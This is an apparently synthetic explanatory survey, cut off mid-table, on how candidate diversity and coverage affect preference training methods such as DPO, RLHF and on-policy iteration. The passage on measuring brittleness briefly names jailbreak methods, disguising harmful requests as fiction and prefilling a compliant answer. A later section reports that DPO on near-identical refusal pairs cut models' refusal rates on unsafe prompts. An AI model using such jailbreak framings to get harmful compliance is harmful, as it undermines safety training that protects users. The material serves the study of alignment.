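# Response diversity and coverage in synthetic preference data

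## How candidate responses become preference training data

Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons between responses. A judge compares two or more responses to the same prompt and says which is better, and training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the better one. Developers use preference training for alignment, which means bringing a model's behaviour into line with what people want, such as making it more helpful and getting it to refuse dangerous requests. It usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers.

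Language models now write most of the responses that go into these comparisons, largely because of cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-labelled comparison at about $1.30 and that of a fully machine-made one at one to two cents. But a judge can only choose among the responses it sees, so how a developer samples them may limit what the trained model can learn. If the responses are all very similar, the result may be brittle alignment, meaning trained behaviour that holds on cases like the training data but fails when the prompt, the partial response or the domain changes.

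### From a prompt to a preference pair

Developers start with a collection of prompts. For each prompt, a generator (a model that writes candidate responses) produces several responses, which form the candidate set. The judge, which can be a person, a language model or a scoring model, compares or rates them. Developers use these judgments to build preference pairs, each with one prompt, one chosen response and one rejected response. They then train the policy on these pairs. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

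Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build such data, writes the resulting dataset as

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(x, \mathbf{y}, s) : x \sim P,\;\; \mathbf{y} \sim S(\cdot \mid x),\;\; s \sim E(\cdot \mid x, \mathbf{y})\}$$

where x is a prompt from the distribution P, **y** is the candidate set, S is the method that produces it, and s is the verdict of the evaluator E. The judge comes after S, so even a perfect judge has nothing to say about a response that S did not produce.

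Banerjee and colleagues describe a typical small pipeline in full. They gave an open model with 8 billion parameters a persona drawn at random from a public collection and had it write a conversation of one to three turns. They then prompted it twice for the final answer, with different random seeds, to get two candidate responses. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, judged each pair 32 times with the order shuffled, and the majority vote decided which response was chosen. On average, 91.9% of the votes on helpfulness agreed with the majority. After filtering, 105,005 helpfulness conversations remained.

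*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models, draws four models at random from a pool and has each answer the prompt. GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen response, and one of the lower-rated answers, picked at random, becomes the rejected response. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o's ratings cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or under four cents a prompt.

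Methods for judging responses vary just as much. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025), one model writes both responses and ranks them, while *TaP* (2025) has at least five different models annotate each pair.

### What training does with the pairs

Most methods begin with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r*(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

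$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model r to the preference pairs, so that it gives chosen responses higher scores than rejected ones. They then look for the policy π that maximises

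$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \text{ over responses from } \pi \;\;-\;\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reference model, π_ref, is the model that preference training starts from, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to it. The KL penalty is used because the reward model is only accurate on responses like those it was trained on.

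Two reinforcement learning algorithms are common for this step. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the update makes a response more likely if it scored above what a second network had predicted. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the second network. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Both algorithms sample new responses from the policy as it changes.

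Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula makes Z(x) cancel, and what remains is a loss that the policy can minimise directly on the pairs:

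$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The chosen response is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and the average is over all pairs. For any response y, h(y) is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for y to the reference model's. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO), and many of the experiments on candidate sets use it.

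The exact solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that depends on the reward, so a response that the reference model would never write stays at zero probability however good it is. Each step of DPO raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, and the update is larger when the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. No other response appears in the gradient. If the two responses are identical, their terms cancel and the pair contributes no gradient.

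### Ways of producing candidates

The simplest way to get several candidate responses is to sample one model repeatedly. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and draws each one from a probability distribution. The temperature T changes this distribution by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose a model gives one continuation a 90% chance and another 10%. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.8 the less likely continuation falls to 6%, and at 0.2 to about 0.002%. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) samples part of its candidate pool at 0.2 and the rest at 0.8, to get some conservative responses and some varied ones. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) samples one response at 0.6 and one at 0.9.

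Candidates sampled from a single model can be hard for a judge to rank. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024), a judge compared five candidates from one model and returned many ties, which the paper attributes to the candidates' common origin. The usual remedy is to pool several models, as *Tulu 3* does. Some developers combine the two approaches. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a pool of outside models supplemented with high-temperature samples from the developers' own.

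Another option is to sample n responses and keep only the best and worst. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) samples four responses from its own model at a temperature of 1.0, scores them with a judge model, and pairs the highest with the lowest. It discards pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because the policy may otherwise learn to write longer responses. The lowest-scoring response may not be the best one to pair with the highest, though. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends using one that scores two standard deviations below the average for its prompt.

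Developers can also deliberately create a contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) builds half its pairs without a judge, taking the chosen response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. In rewriting, a model criticises a draft against a written principle and revises it, so that the draft and revision can form a pair. Song mentions this kind of loop in Constitutional AI, a method from 2022. A model can also write both responses itself. In *PLURAL* (2026), the system prompt gives the model a person's answers to a values survey and instructs it to write a question that person might ask an AI, an answer they would prefer and one they would not. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) uses what it calls negatively correlated sampling, in which one model writes the candidates conditionally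 on each other, so that one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

### On-policy data, support and coverage

On-policy data are candidate responses written by the model being trained, while off-policy data come from other models or from people. Researchers use these terms loosely. *Tulu 3*, for example, counts a pair as on-policy if one of its two responses comes from the fine-tuned model that DPO will start from. If the dataset is fixed, even pairs written entirely by that model become increasingly off-policy as training changes the model.

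The support of a sampling method is the set of responses, or kinds of behaviour, that it can produce. A language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so its support includes nearly all text unless the sampling settings restrict it. Common settings do this by setting the probability of some tokens to zero. LLM-jp-4, for example, uses nucleus sampling at 95%, which at every step keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95% probability. For most purposes, however, a behaviour must also be likely enough to appear in the number of samples a developer can pay for.

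Coverage describes how well the distribution that produced the data, μ, includes the responses that the target policy, π, would give. A common measure is the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts x and responses y. If the target policy would give some response half the time and the generator gives it once in a thousand samples, the maximum is at least 500. If the generator never gives it, the maximum is infinite. Theorems about what a policy can learn from a fixed set of responses, such as those in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), depend on such quantities.

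### Four kinds of diversity

"Diverse preference data" can mean four different things, and a developer can have plenty of one with very little of another.

*Diversity of prompts* is the range of questions in the dataset. *Tulu 3* found that adding unique prompts improved performance on several measures, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. Expanding one dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining the four existing responses to each prompt barely changed average results. Because the expansion added no new responses, it does not show whether new responses to the same prompts would have helped.

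*Candidate diversity* is how much the responses in one candidate set differ from one another. Banerjee and colleagues used personas to vary their prompts, but took both answers to every prompt from the same 8-billion-parameter model at the same settings. Their dataset therefore has diverse prompts but may have low candidate diversity.

Diversity of annotators' preferences means differences among the people who judge the responses. *PLURAL* builds separate pairs of responses for each survey participant because people disagree about values. However varied their outlooks, annotators cannot express them if both responses in a pair take the same position.

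*Output diversity* is how much the trained model's own responses to one prompt differ. It is a result of training, so a low value could be caused by the loss or the judge just as easily as by a narrow candidate set.

### The odds of sampling a rare behaviour

If a behaviour has probability p in each response, and the responses are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n responses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1% and n = 4, the size of the candidate sets in *Tulu 3* and LLM-jp-4, the behaviour would appear in about 3.9% of candidate sets.

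| Chance per response | In a set of 2 | In a set of 4 | In a set of 64 | Samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 34.4% | 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 47.4% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 2,995 |

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question with GRPO, a large group by the standards of preference data. Even so, a behaviour with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each response would be missing from about 94% of such groups.

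Using a pool of models changes the calculation, since a behaviour that one model never shows may be common in another. Suppose one model out of 22 shows a behaviour in a fifth of its responses and the other 21 never do. If each candidate set contains one response from each of four models drawn at random, the behaviour appears in 3.6% of sets.

These figures are for a single prompt, but a dataset has many. Across 105,005 pairs, a behaviour with a 1% chance per response would appear in about 2,090 pairs, and one with a 0.1% chance in about 210. A large dataset will therefore usually contain some examples of a rare behaviour, unless the behaviour occurs mainly on prompts that the dataset leaves out. Experiments are needed to determine whether a few hundred examples are enough for the policy to generalise to other prompts.

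Selection can further reduce the number of unsafe responses in the data. Suppose one response in a set of four is unsafe and the judge does not rate it highest. Under the rule in *Tulu 3*, it has a one-in-three chance of becoming the rejected response and is otherwise left out. Under the LLM-jp-4 rule, it always becomes the rejected response if the judge scores it lowest, barring ties and the length filter.

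### How researchers measure brittleness

One approach is to test the trained model in domains that its training left out. *DeepSeekMath* ran reinforcement learning only on questions related to two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, and on every other benchmark tested. Training on narrow prompts therefore does not necessarily produce a brittle model. However, the other benchmarks also covered mathematics, and the candidate sets were large, with 64 samples per question.

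Testers usually measure safety training by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the model to comply with a harmful request, for instance by disguising it as fiction or supplying the first words of a compliant answer. The rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers try, and a low rate against familiar attacks is weak evidence that the model will resist new ones.

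A third test checks whether training instils a preference that the experimenters specify in advance. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a judge model labels the candidates according to such a preference, such as one for responses that express traditional values, and the researchers measure how well several training methods instil it. Because the judge and prompts stay the same throughout, a difference in how well the preference is learned suggests that the candidates are the cause.

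### The claim under test

Song's survey ends with six design principles for alignment data, including "Coverage Precedes Optimization". Song writes that "Alignment is limited to sampled behaviors" and that developers should put exploration and diversity first "to prevent brittle alignment on narrow supports". The reasoning is that when candidate responses are nearly identical, even an expert judge has no meaningful difference to report, so the training gradient shrinks towards zero.

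Song distilled this design principle from existing methods in a survey, so the principle is not itself evidence. It combines two claims. The first, that a response absent from the pairs gets no direct training signal, follows from the DPO loss. The second, that narrow candidate sets make alignment brittle, is empirical. A fair test of it has to vary the candidates while keeping the prompts, judge and training method fixed, then look at cases outside the training data. Few studies do all of that. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, found that most of the gain from synthetic pairs came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. They suspect that using a single generator and a single judge limited further gains, but they did not test this with a second generator.

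Preference pairs about one subject can also shift a model's answers about another, because every response depends on the same parameters. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) found almost no brand names in the training pairs of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, yet the models' tastes changed. Asked to choose a sauce, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 picked pesto 5% of the time before any fine-tuning, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the same model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. Some of this drift may come from the model that judges the candidates, which was GPT-4o for Tulu 3. Where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tulu's base model favoured, DPO moved Tulu's choices 8 points towards GPT-4o's, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. The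 comparison is approximate because the researchers had to query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the candidates.

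## What theory says a fixed set of responses can teach

The DPO loss involves only the two responses in each pair, but training on a pair can also raise or lower the probability of responses that no judge has seen, because a language model spreads its probability over everything it could write. Whether this change helps or harms the model depends largely on coverage and on how training on one response affects others.

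### One comparison among three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. A generator writes y₁ and y₂ equally often and never writes y₃, and judges prefer y₁ to y₂ two times in three. If the generator is also the reference model and β is 1, the loss depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂, and it is lowest when y₁ is twice as likely as y₂.

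The policy (2/3, 1/3, 0) has this ratio, but so does (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). Both have an average loss of 0.637, the lowest possible, even though the second policy produces y₃ 70% of the time. A million more comparisons of y₁ with y₂ would give a more precise estimate of the ratio but no reason to prefer either policy.

The same gap exists in any dataset. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that both responses in a pair can lose probability while the ratio between them moves in the right direction. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this problem "likelihood underdetermination" and attributes it to a simplification in DPO's regulariser, the part of the loss meant to keep the policy near the reference model. The full regulariser would determine how far the probabilities of unseen responses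 can move, but computing it exactly requires going through every possible response, so the paper's method uses an approximation.

The problem is worse when each pair has only one judgment. If y₁ wins the only comparison, the loss keeps falling however large the ratio becomes. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analysed this case in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. They proved that training can reach the lowest loss by driving the rejected responses to zero probability while leaving the chosen ones any positive probability, however small. A policy close to (0.001, 0, 0.999) would qualify. Changing β affects how quickly training approaches such a policy but does not rule it out.

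### Global coverage and coverage within a KL ball

*The Importance of Online Data*, by Yuda Song and colleagues, works out how much coverage different training methods need. It assumes that the reference model also generates the candidates. The stronger of its two conditions, global coverage, requires a finite constant C_glo such that

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\mathrm{glo}} \qquad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

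"Every policy" includes one that always gives the same response, so the reference model must give each possible response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. The three-response example violates this condition because its reference model gives y₃ zero probability.

The weaker condition requires the same inequality only for policies in a KL ball, meaning those whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most ε. Its constant, C_ε, is never larger than C_glo and may be much smaller.

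The proof that DPO can fail without global coverage is generous to DPO. Any policy trained with DPO implies a reward for each response, and the proof assumes that on responses the reference model writes, these rewards differ from the true ones by an average squared error of at most ε_dpo. It then constructs a policy that meets this standard but rates y₁ and y₂ too low, each by the square root of ε_dpo. Compared with the best policy, this multiplies both of their probabilities by

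$$\exp\!\big(-\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}/\beta\big)$$

and the probability they lose has to go to y₃. With β at 0.1 and an average squared error of just 0.0001, y₃ gets 9.5%. Since the reference model never writes y₃, the KL divergence is infinite, and the KL-penalised objective falls to minus infinity.

The theorem shows only that accurate rewards on the covered responses do not rule out such a policy, not that gradient descent will find one. The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL term, and y₃ could be an excellent response.

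Reinforcement learning with a reward model starts from the same pairs, and the reward model has no information about y₃ either. But this method computes its KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, so if the policy starts writing y₃, the response appears in those samples and is penalised. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that if the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′, the KL divergence of the resulting policy is at most 2R′/β. The policy therefore stays inside a ball, and the weaker coverage condition is enough. The guarantee would fail if the reward model could give y₃ an unlimited score, but developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, so it is reasonable to assume a limit.

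If J is the objective and π* the best policy, the error bounds for the two methods are

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}) = O\big(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}}\big)$$

where ε_reward is the reward model's average squared error on the generator's responses. The coverage constants appear because a mistake that is rare in the data may be common in the policy's output. If the policy writes a response 100 times as often as the generator did, an error in that response's reward can matter 100 times as much.

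### A KL penalty on fresh samples

If the reference model in the example is changed to write y₃ once in a thousand responses and split the rest evenly between y₁ and y₂, the KL divergence from it is 0.06 for (2/3, 1/3, 0) and 4.24 for (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). The two policies still have the same DPO loss, so even a small penalty on the KL divergence favours the first.

*The Importance of Online Data* turns this idea into a method called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Each training step computes the DPO loss on stored pairs, samples fresh responses from the current policy, and uses them to estimate and penalise the KL divergence. Nobody labels the fresh responses, so they add no information about what judges prefer.

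The experiments compared HyPO with DPO on a summarisation task. At 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, while the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. At 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, but that gap is less certain because the standard deviation across three runs was about 2.5 points for each method. Both methods used the same preference pairs, so some of DPO's weakness on this task came from where the policy drifted.

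HyPO's results on general chat were more modest. Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially scored 8.10 on the MT-Bench conversation test. DPO lowered the score to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0, HyPO scored 30.7% and DPO 28.4%, though HyPO's training in this experiment also penalised long responses. HyPO took 18 hours to train and DPO took three. On summarisation, HyPO also remained behind PPO. *The Importance of Online Data* suggests that a separate reward model may generalise better, a possible advantage that the coverage argument does not account for.

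Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to add a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, so that responses in the dataset stay likely. In the example, this term would also penalize (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), which takes probability away from both y₁ and y₂. But Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that DPO with such a term can still fail when the data cover the best policy but not every alternative.

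### Whether an unseen response keeps its probability

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, seem to reach a different conclusion about responses missing from the data. They prove that if a high-reward response lies outside the support of the data, a gradient descent step on the DPO loss does not change its probability. They conclude that DPO cannot promote a good behaviour that never appears in the candidate responses.

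A small calculation shows that the statement is not literally true. Suppose a policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. It computes them with a softmax, which exponentiates each response's score, called a logit, and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. If each response has its own logit, a DPO step raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves the third unchanged. Changing the first two logits by +0.1 and −0.1 gives probabilities of about 0.535, 0.175 and 0.290. The third probability falls because the probabilities must add up to one. If the second response is chosen and the first rejected, the third probability rises to about 0.308.

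The theorem's proof works with the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for each response. It treats each of these log-ratios as a free variable that moves only according to its own derivative. A response that never appears in the data has a derivative of zero, so its log-ratio stays still. This requires assuming that

- the policy does not rescale its probabilities after the update, and
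- no two responses share parameters, so an update for one response cannot affect another.

Neither holds for a language model. The proof also averages over unlimited data and drops second-order terms in the step size, but these are more ordinary simplifications.

A weaker version of the result still holds. When every response has its own logit, training changes the probabilities of all unseen responses by the same factor, so a good unseen response cannot become more likely relative to a bad one. In this sense, a behaviour missing from the candidates gets no direct training signal.

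*The Importance of Online Data* tested a similar case with 500 responses that had no features in common, using 10,000 labelled pairs drawn only from the first 250. During DPO training, the average probability of the unseen responses rose, regardless of how good they were. Whether it rises or falls seems to depend on the set-up, since plain gradient descent on separate logits from a uniform starting policy would lower it. In either case, the training cannot pick out the best unseen response.

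### When shared parameters help

Shared parameters let a language model learn about responses that its training pairs leave out. *The Importance of Online Data* illustrates this with three responses, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and the judges compare only the first two. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. The paper prints the weights as 10 and 1, which would make the first response the best, but its conclusion requires weights of 1 and 10. With those weights, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10.

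Judges would then prefer the second response to the first about 99% of the time. From these preferences, DPO can learn that the second feature is worth 9 points more than the first, so the third response beats the second by another 4.5 points. With β at 1, the trained policy gives the third response a probability of 98.9%, the second 1.1% and the first almost zero. Both responses in the training pairs become less likely, and the policy learns to give the best response, which no judge has seen.

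The data never contain the third response, so the largest probability ratio, one measure of coverage, is infinite. A feature-based measure used in this literature instead measures how well the data determine each direction in feature space. If the generator writes the first two responses equally often, each of them scores 2 on this measure and the third scores 10, which means the third is harder to learn about than the others, but not impossible.

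A simulation with 100 responses of 16 features each gave the same pattern. The pairs covered only 50 of the responses and left out the best one. Under both DPO and reinforcement learning, the best response became more likely while the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell. *C2-DPO* (2025) similarly reports that the best performance usually came from making some unseen answers more likely. A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is therefore not always a sign of failure.

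This kind of learning works only if the model uses the right features and the pattern continues beyond the data. Suppose the second feature is length, and judges prefer a medium-length answer to a short one. A linear model predicts that a very long answer is better still, even if judges would hate it. Only a candidate set that includes a very long answer could correct the mistake.

### Likelihood displacement

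Shared parameters can also move probability to the opposite of what the developer wants. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for training that reduces the loss while making the chosen responses less likely. When the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, that probability must go to responses outside the data, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

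They found catastrophic cases in about the simplest setting possible. They gave a model a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement and used DPO to train it to prefer one single-word answer over another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the answers that became more likely.

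An invented example shows the mechanism. Each word has two numbers, the first measuring how affirmative it is and the second how emphatic. "No" is at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.3, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). The model also represents the prompt as two numbers, and it scores a word by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves the prompt's numbers along the difference between the two words, (0.3, −1). A move of exactly that size lowers the score of "Never" by 1.39, lowers that of "No" by 0.3 and raises that of "Yes" by 0.3. If the model starts at 85% "No", 5% "Never" and 10% "Yes", a move five times as large leaves "No" at 30% and "Yes" at 70%. The loss has improved because "Never" has practically disappeared. "Yes" gains because "Never" is slightly less affirmative than "No", so moving away from "Never" also moves the prompt's numbers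 towards "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score from the model's hidden embeddings, its internal representations of the text so far. The score sums these embeddings over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. The researchers trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. Chosen responses lost more probability when the pairs had higher scores, and gained probability when the scores were low. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this loss, so two responses can be worded differently and still be too similar for safe training.

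They then tested models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, each model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and if both responses were of the same type, a reward model ranked them. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse more, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

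This is direct evidence that narrow candidate sets can make a model less safe. According to Song's survey, nearly identical candidates shrink the training gradient, but here the gradient was still strong enough to lower the models' refusal rates. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates above their starting point. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. Adding a supervised term also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less. Responses written by a varied set of other models and labelled by people caused no displacement either, although that comparison changed both the candidates and the labels.

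These were small models trained only to refuse, and DPO often improves general instruction-following. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign there.

### How large the constants become

In practice the coverage constants are finite, because a language model gives almost any text a nonzero probability, but they can be extremely large. If a reference model gives each of the 50 tokens in an ordinary answer a 50% chance, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵, and global coverage would need a constant of at least 10¹⁵.

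Staying inside a KL ball does not necessarily keep the constant in the error bound small. The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so the largest ratio is at least the exponential of the KL divergence. HyPO's 2.8-billion-parameter policy has a KL divergence of 49, so its largest ratio is at least about 2 × 10²¹. With a constant this large, the bound is useless for predicting how well the policy will perform.

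Training can also favour a bad response that the reference model almost never writes. In an example adapted from *The Importance of Online Data*, all responses to a prompt are equally good except one, which is 1 point worse. The reference model writes it once in a million samples. The learned reward is correct for the other responses but puts this one 3 points above them. The average squared error on the reference model's responses is only 0.000016. But with β at 0.1, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies the bad response's probability by e³⁰ before rescaling, so the policy writes almost nothing else. This can happen just as easily with a reward model as with DPO's implied rewards, provided scores can differ by 3 points.

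Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this purpose. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster as the policy's probability for a response rises above the reference model's. Their method, χPO, makes a small change to the DPO loss by replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. In the example, the policy that exactly solves their objective produces the bad response only about 28 times in a million.

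χPO provably needs the data to cover only the policy it is compared with, and provably never ends up much worse than the reference model. Part of DPO's failure on narrow data therefore comes from the algorithm. But χPO is guaranteed to match only policies that the data cover well, so it has no guarantee of finding better responses outside the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that every method that learns from a fixed set of pairs has a worst-case limit, which also depends on coverage.

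Worst-case results like these have to hold even for problems designed to make learning difficult. Real responses have a lot in common, as in the two-feature example, so a model may learn to refuse a thousand differently worded requests from a handful of pairs. A developer cannot use the theory to predict how often that will happen, because it depends on the model's internal representations.

The theory also relies on the Bradley–Terry model to extend judgments to pairs that nobody has compared. If y₁ beats y₂ two times in three, and y₂ beats y₃ two times in three, the model implies that y₁ beats y₃ four times in five. Real judges may prefer y₁ at a different rate, for instance because they weigh different qualities in different comparisons. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network cannot remove this kind of error, since any method that gives each response a single score implies the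 same rate.

Coverage is only one reason why training methods differ in performance. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that reward-model reinforcement learning, DPO and a version of DPO that collects new pairs during training can each perform best, depending on what the reward model and the policy cannot represent. In one construction where the true reward depends on only a few features, learning a separate reward model takes far fewer samples than DPO. An experiment in which reinforcement learning beats DPO therefore does not by itself show that narrow candidates caused the difference.

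## How repeated sampling and exploration widen coverage

A policy trained on a fixed set of responses can start to write responses that no judge has seen. If the developer keeps collecting responses from the policy during training, the judge can evaluate the new ones, and the next update can correct a bad response or reinforce a good one.

### Training in rounds

Iterative preference training repeats four steps:

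1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A judge compares them.
3. The developer adds the new preference pairs to the old ones, or replaces the old ones.
4. DPO or another method updates the policy, which then writes the next batch.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, argue for this procedure because no fixed dataset can cover every combination of prompt and response, so a reward model trained on the starting model's responses becomes less accurate as the policy changes. They note that the teams behind Claude and Llama 2 already worked in rounds, collecting new comparisons about once a week, and that the Llama 2 team began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in its training data throughout.

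Over several rounds, the choice of reference model for the KL penalty affects how strongly the policy comes to favour higher-reward responses. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 1. The exact solution to the penalised objective gives the better response a probability of 73%. But if each round uses the previous round's policy as the reference, the effect of the reward compounds, and the better response's probability reaches 99.3% after five rounds. Using the original reference model in every round prevents this compounding.

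### How each round improves the next

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, by Juno Kim and colleagues, explains why fresh samples help even without deliberate exploration. As a policy moves closer to the target, it generates more of the responses the target would produce, so the next batch of comparisons is more informative about them. The paper calls this the coverage improvement principle.

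The analysis describes each policy by a list of weights on known features of the responses. Let r be the distance between the current weights and the target's, and let R be the largest distance possible. C(r) is the worst coverage constant of any policy within distance r of the target, measured in features rather than as a ratio of probabilities. It falls to 1 as r approaches zero. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, and assuming that β is about 1/R, training on n fresh pairs guarantees a new distance of about

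$$r_{\text{new}} \approx R\,\sqrt{C(r)/n}$$

Suppose that C(r) is eʳ and that training starts at the largest distance, R = 10. The starting model's coverage constant is about 22,000. With 50,000 pairs per round, the distance falls to 6.6 after one round, 1.2 after two, 0.08 after three and 0.05 after four. If all 200,000 pairs came from the starting model instead, the same formula would give a distance of 3.3. With 20,000 pairs per round, it gives 10.5 after the first round, which is more than the starting distance, so it guarantees no progress however many rounds follow.

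Kim and colleagues turn this into a comparison of sample sizes. If C is the starting model's coverage constant and ε is the distance that training has to reach, then

$$n_{\text{fixed}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\left(C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon},\; \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The first expression is a worst-case limit on every method that uses only the starting model's responses. The second is enough for on-policy DPO. With R = 10 and C = 22,000, they give:

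| Distance to reach | Pairs needed from the starting model | Pairs needed with on-policy DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 51,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 101,000 |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million |

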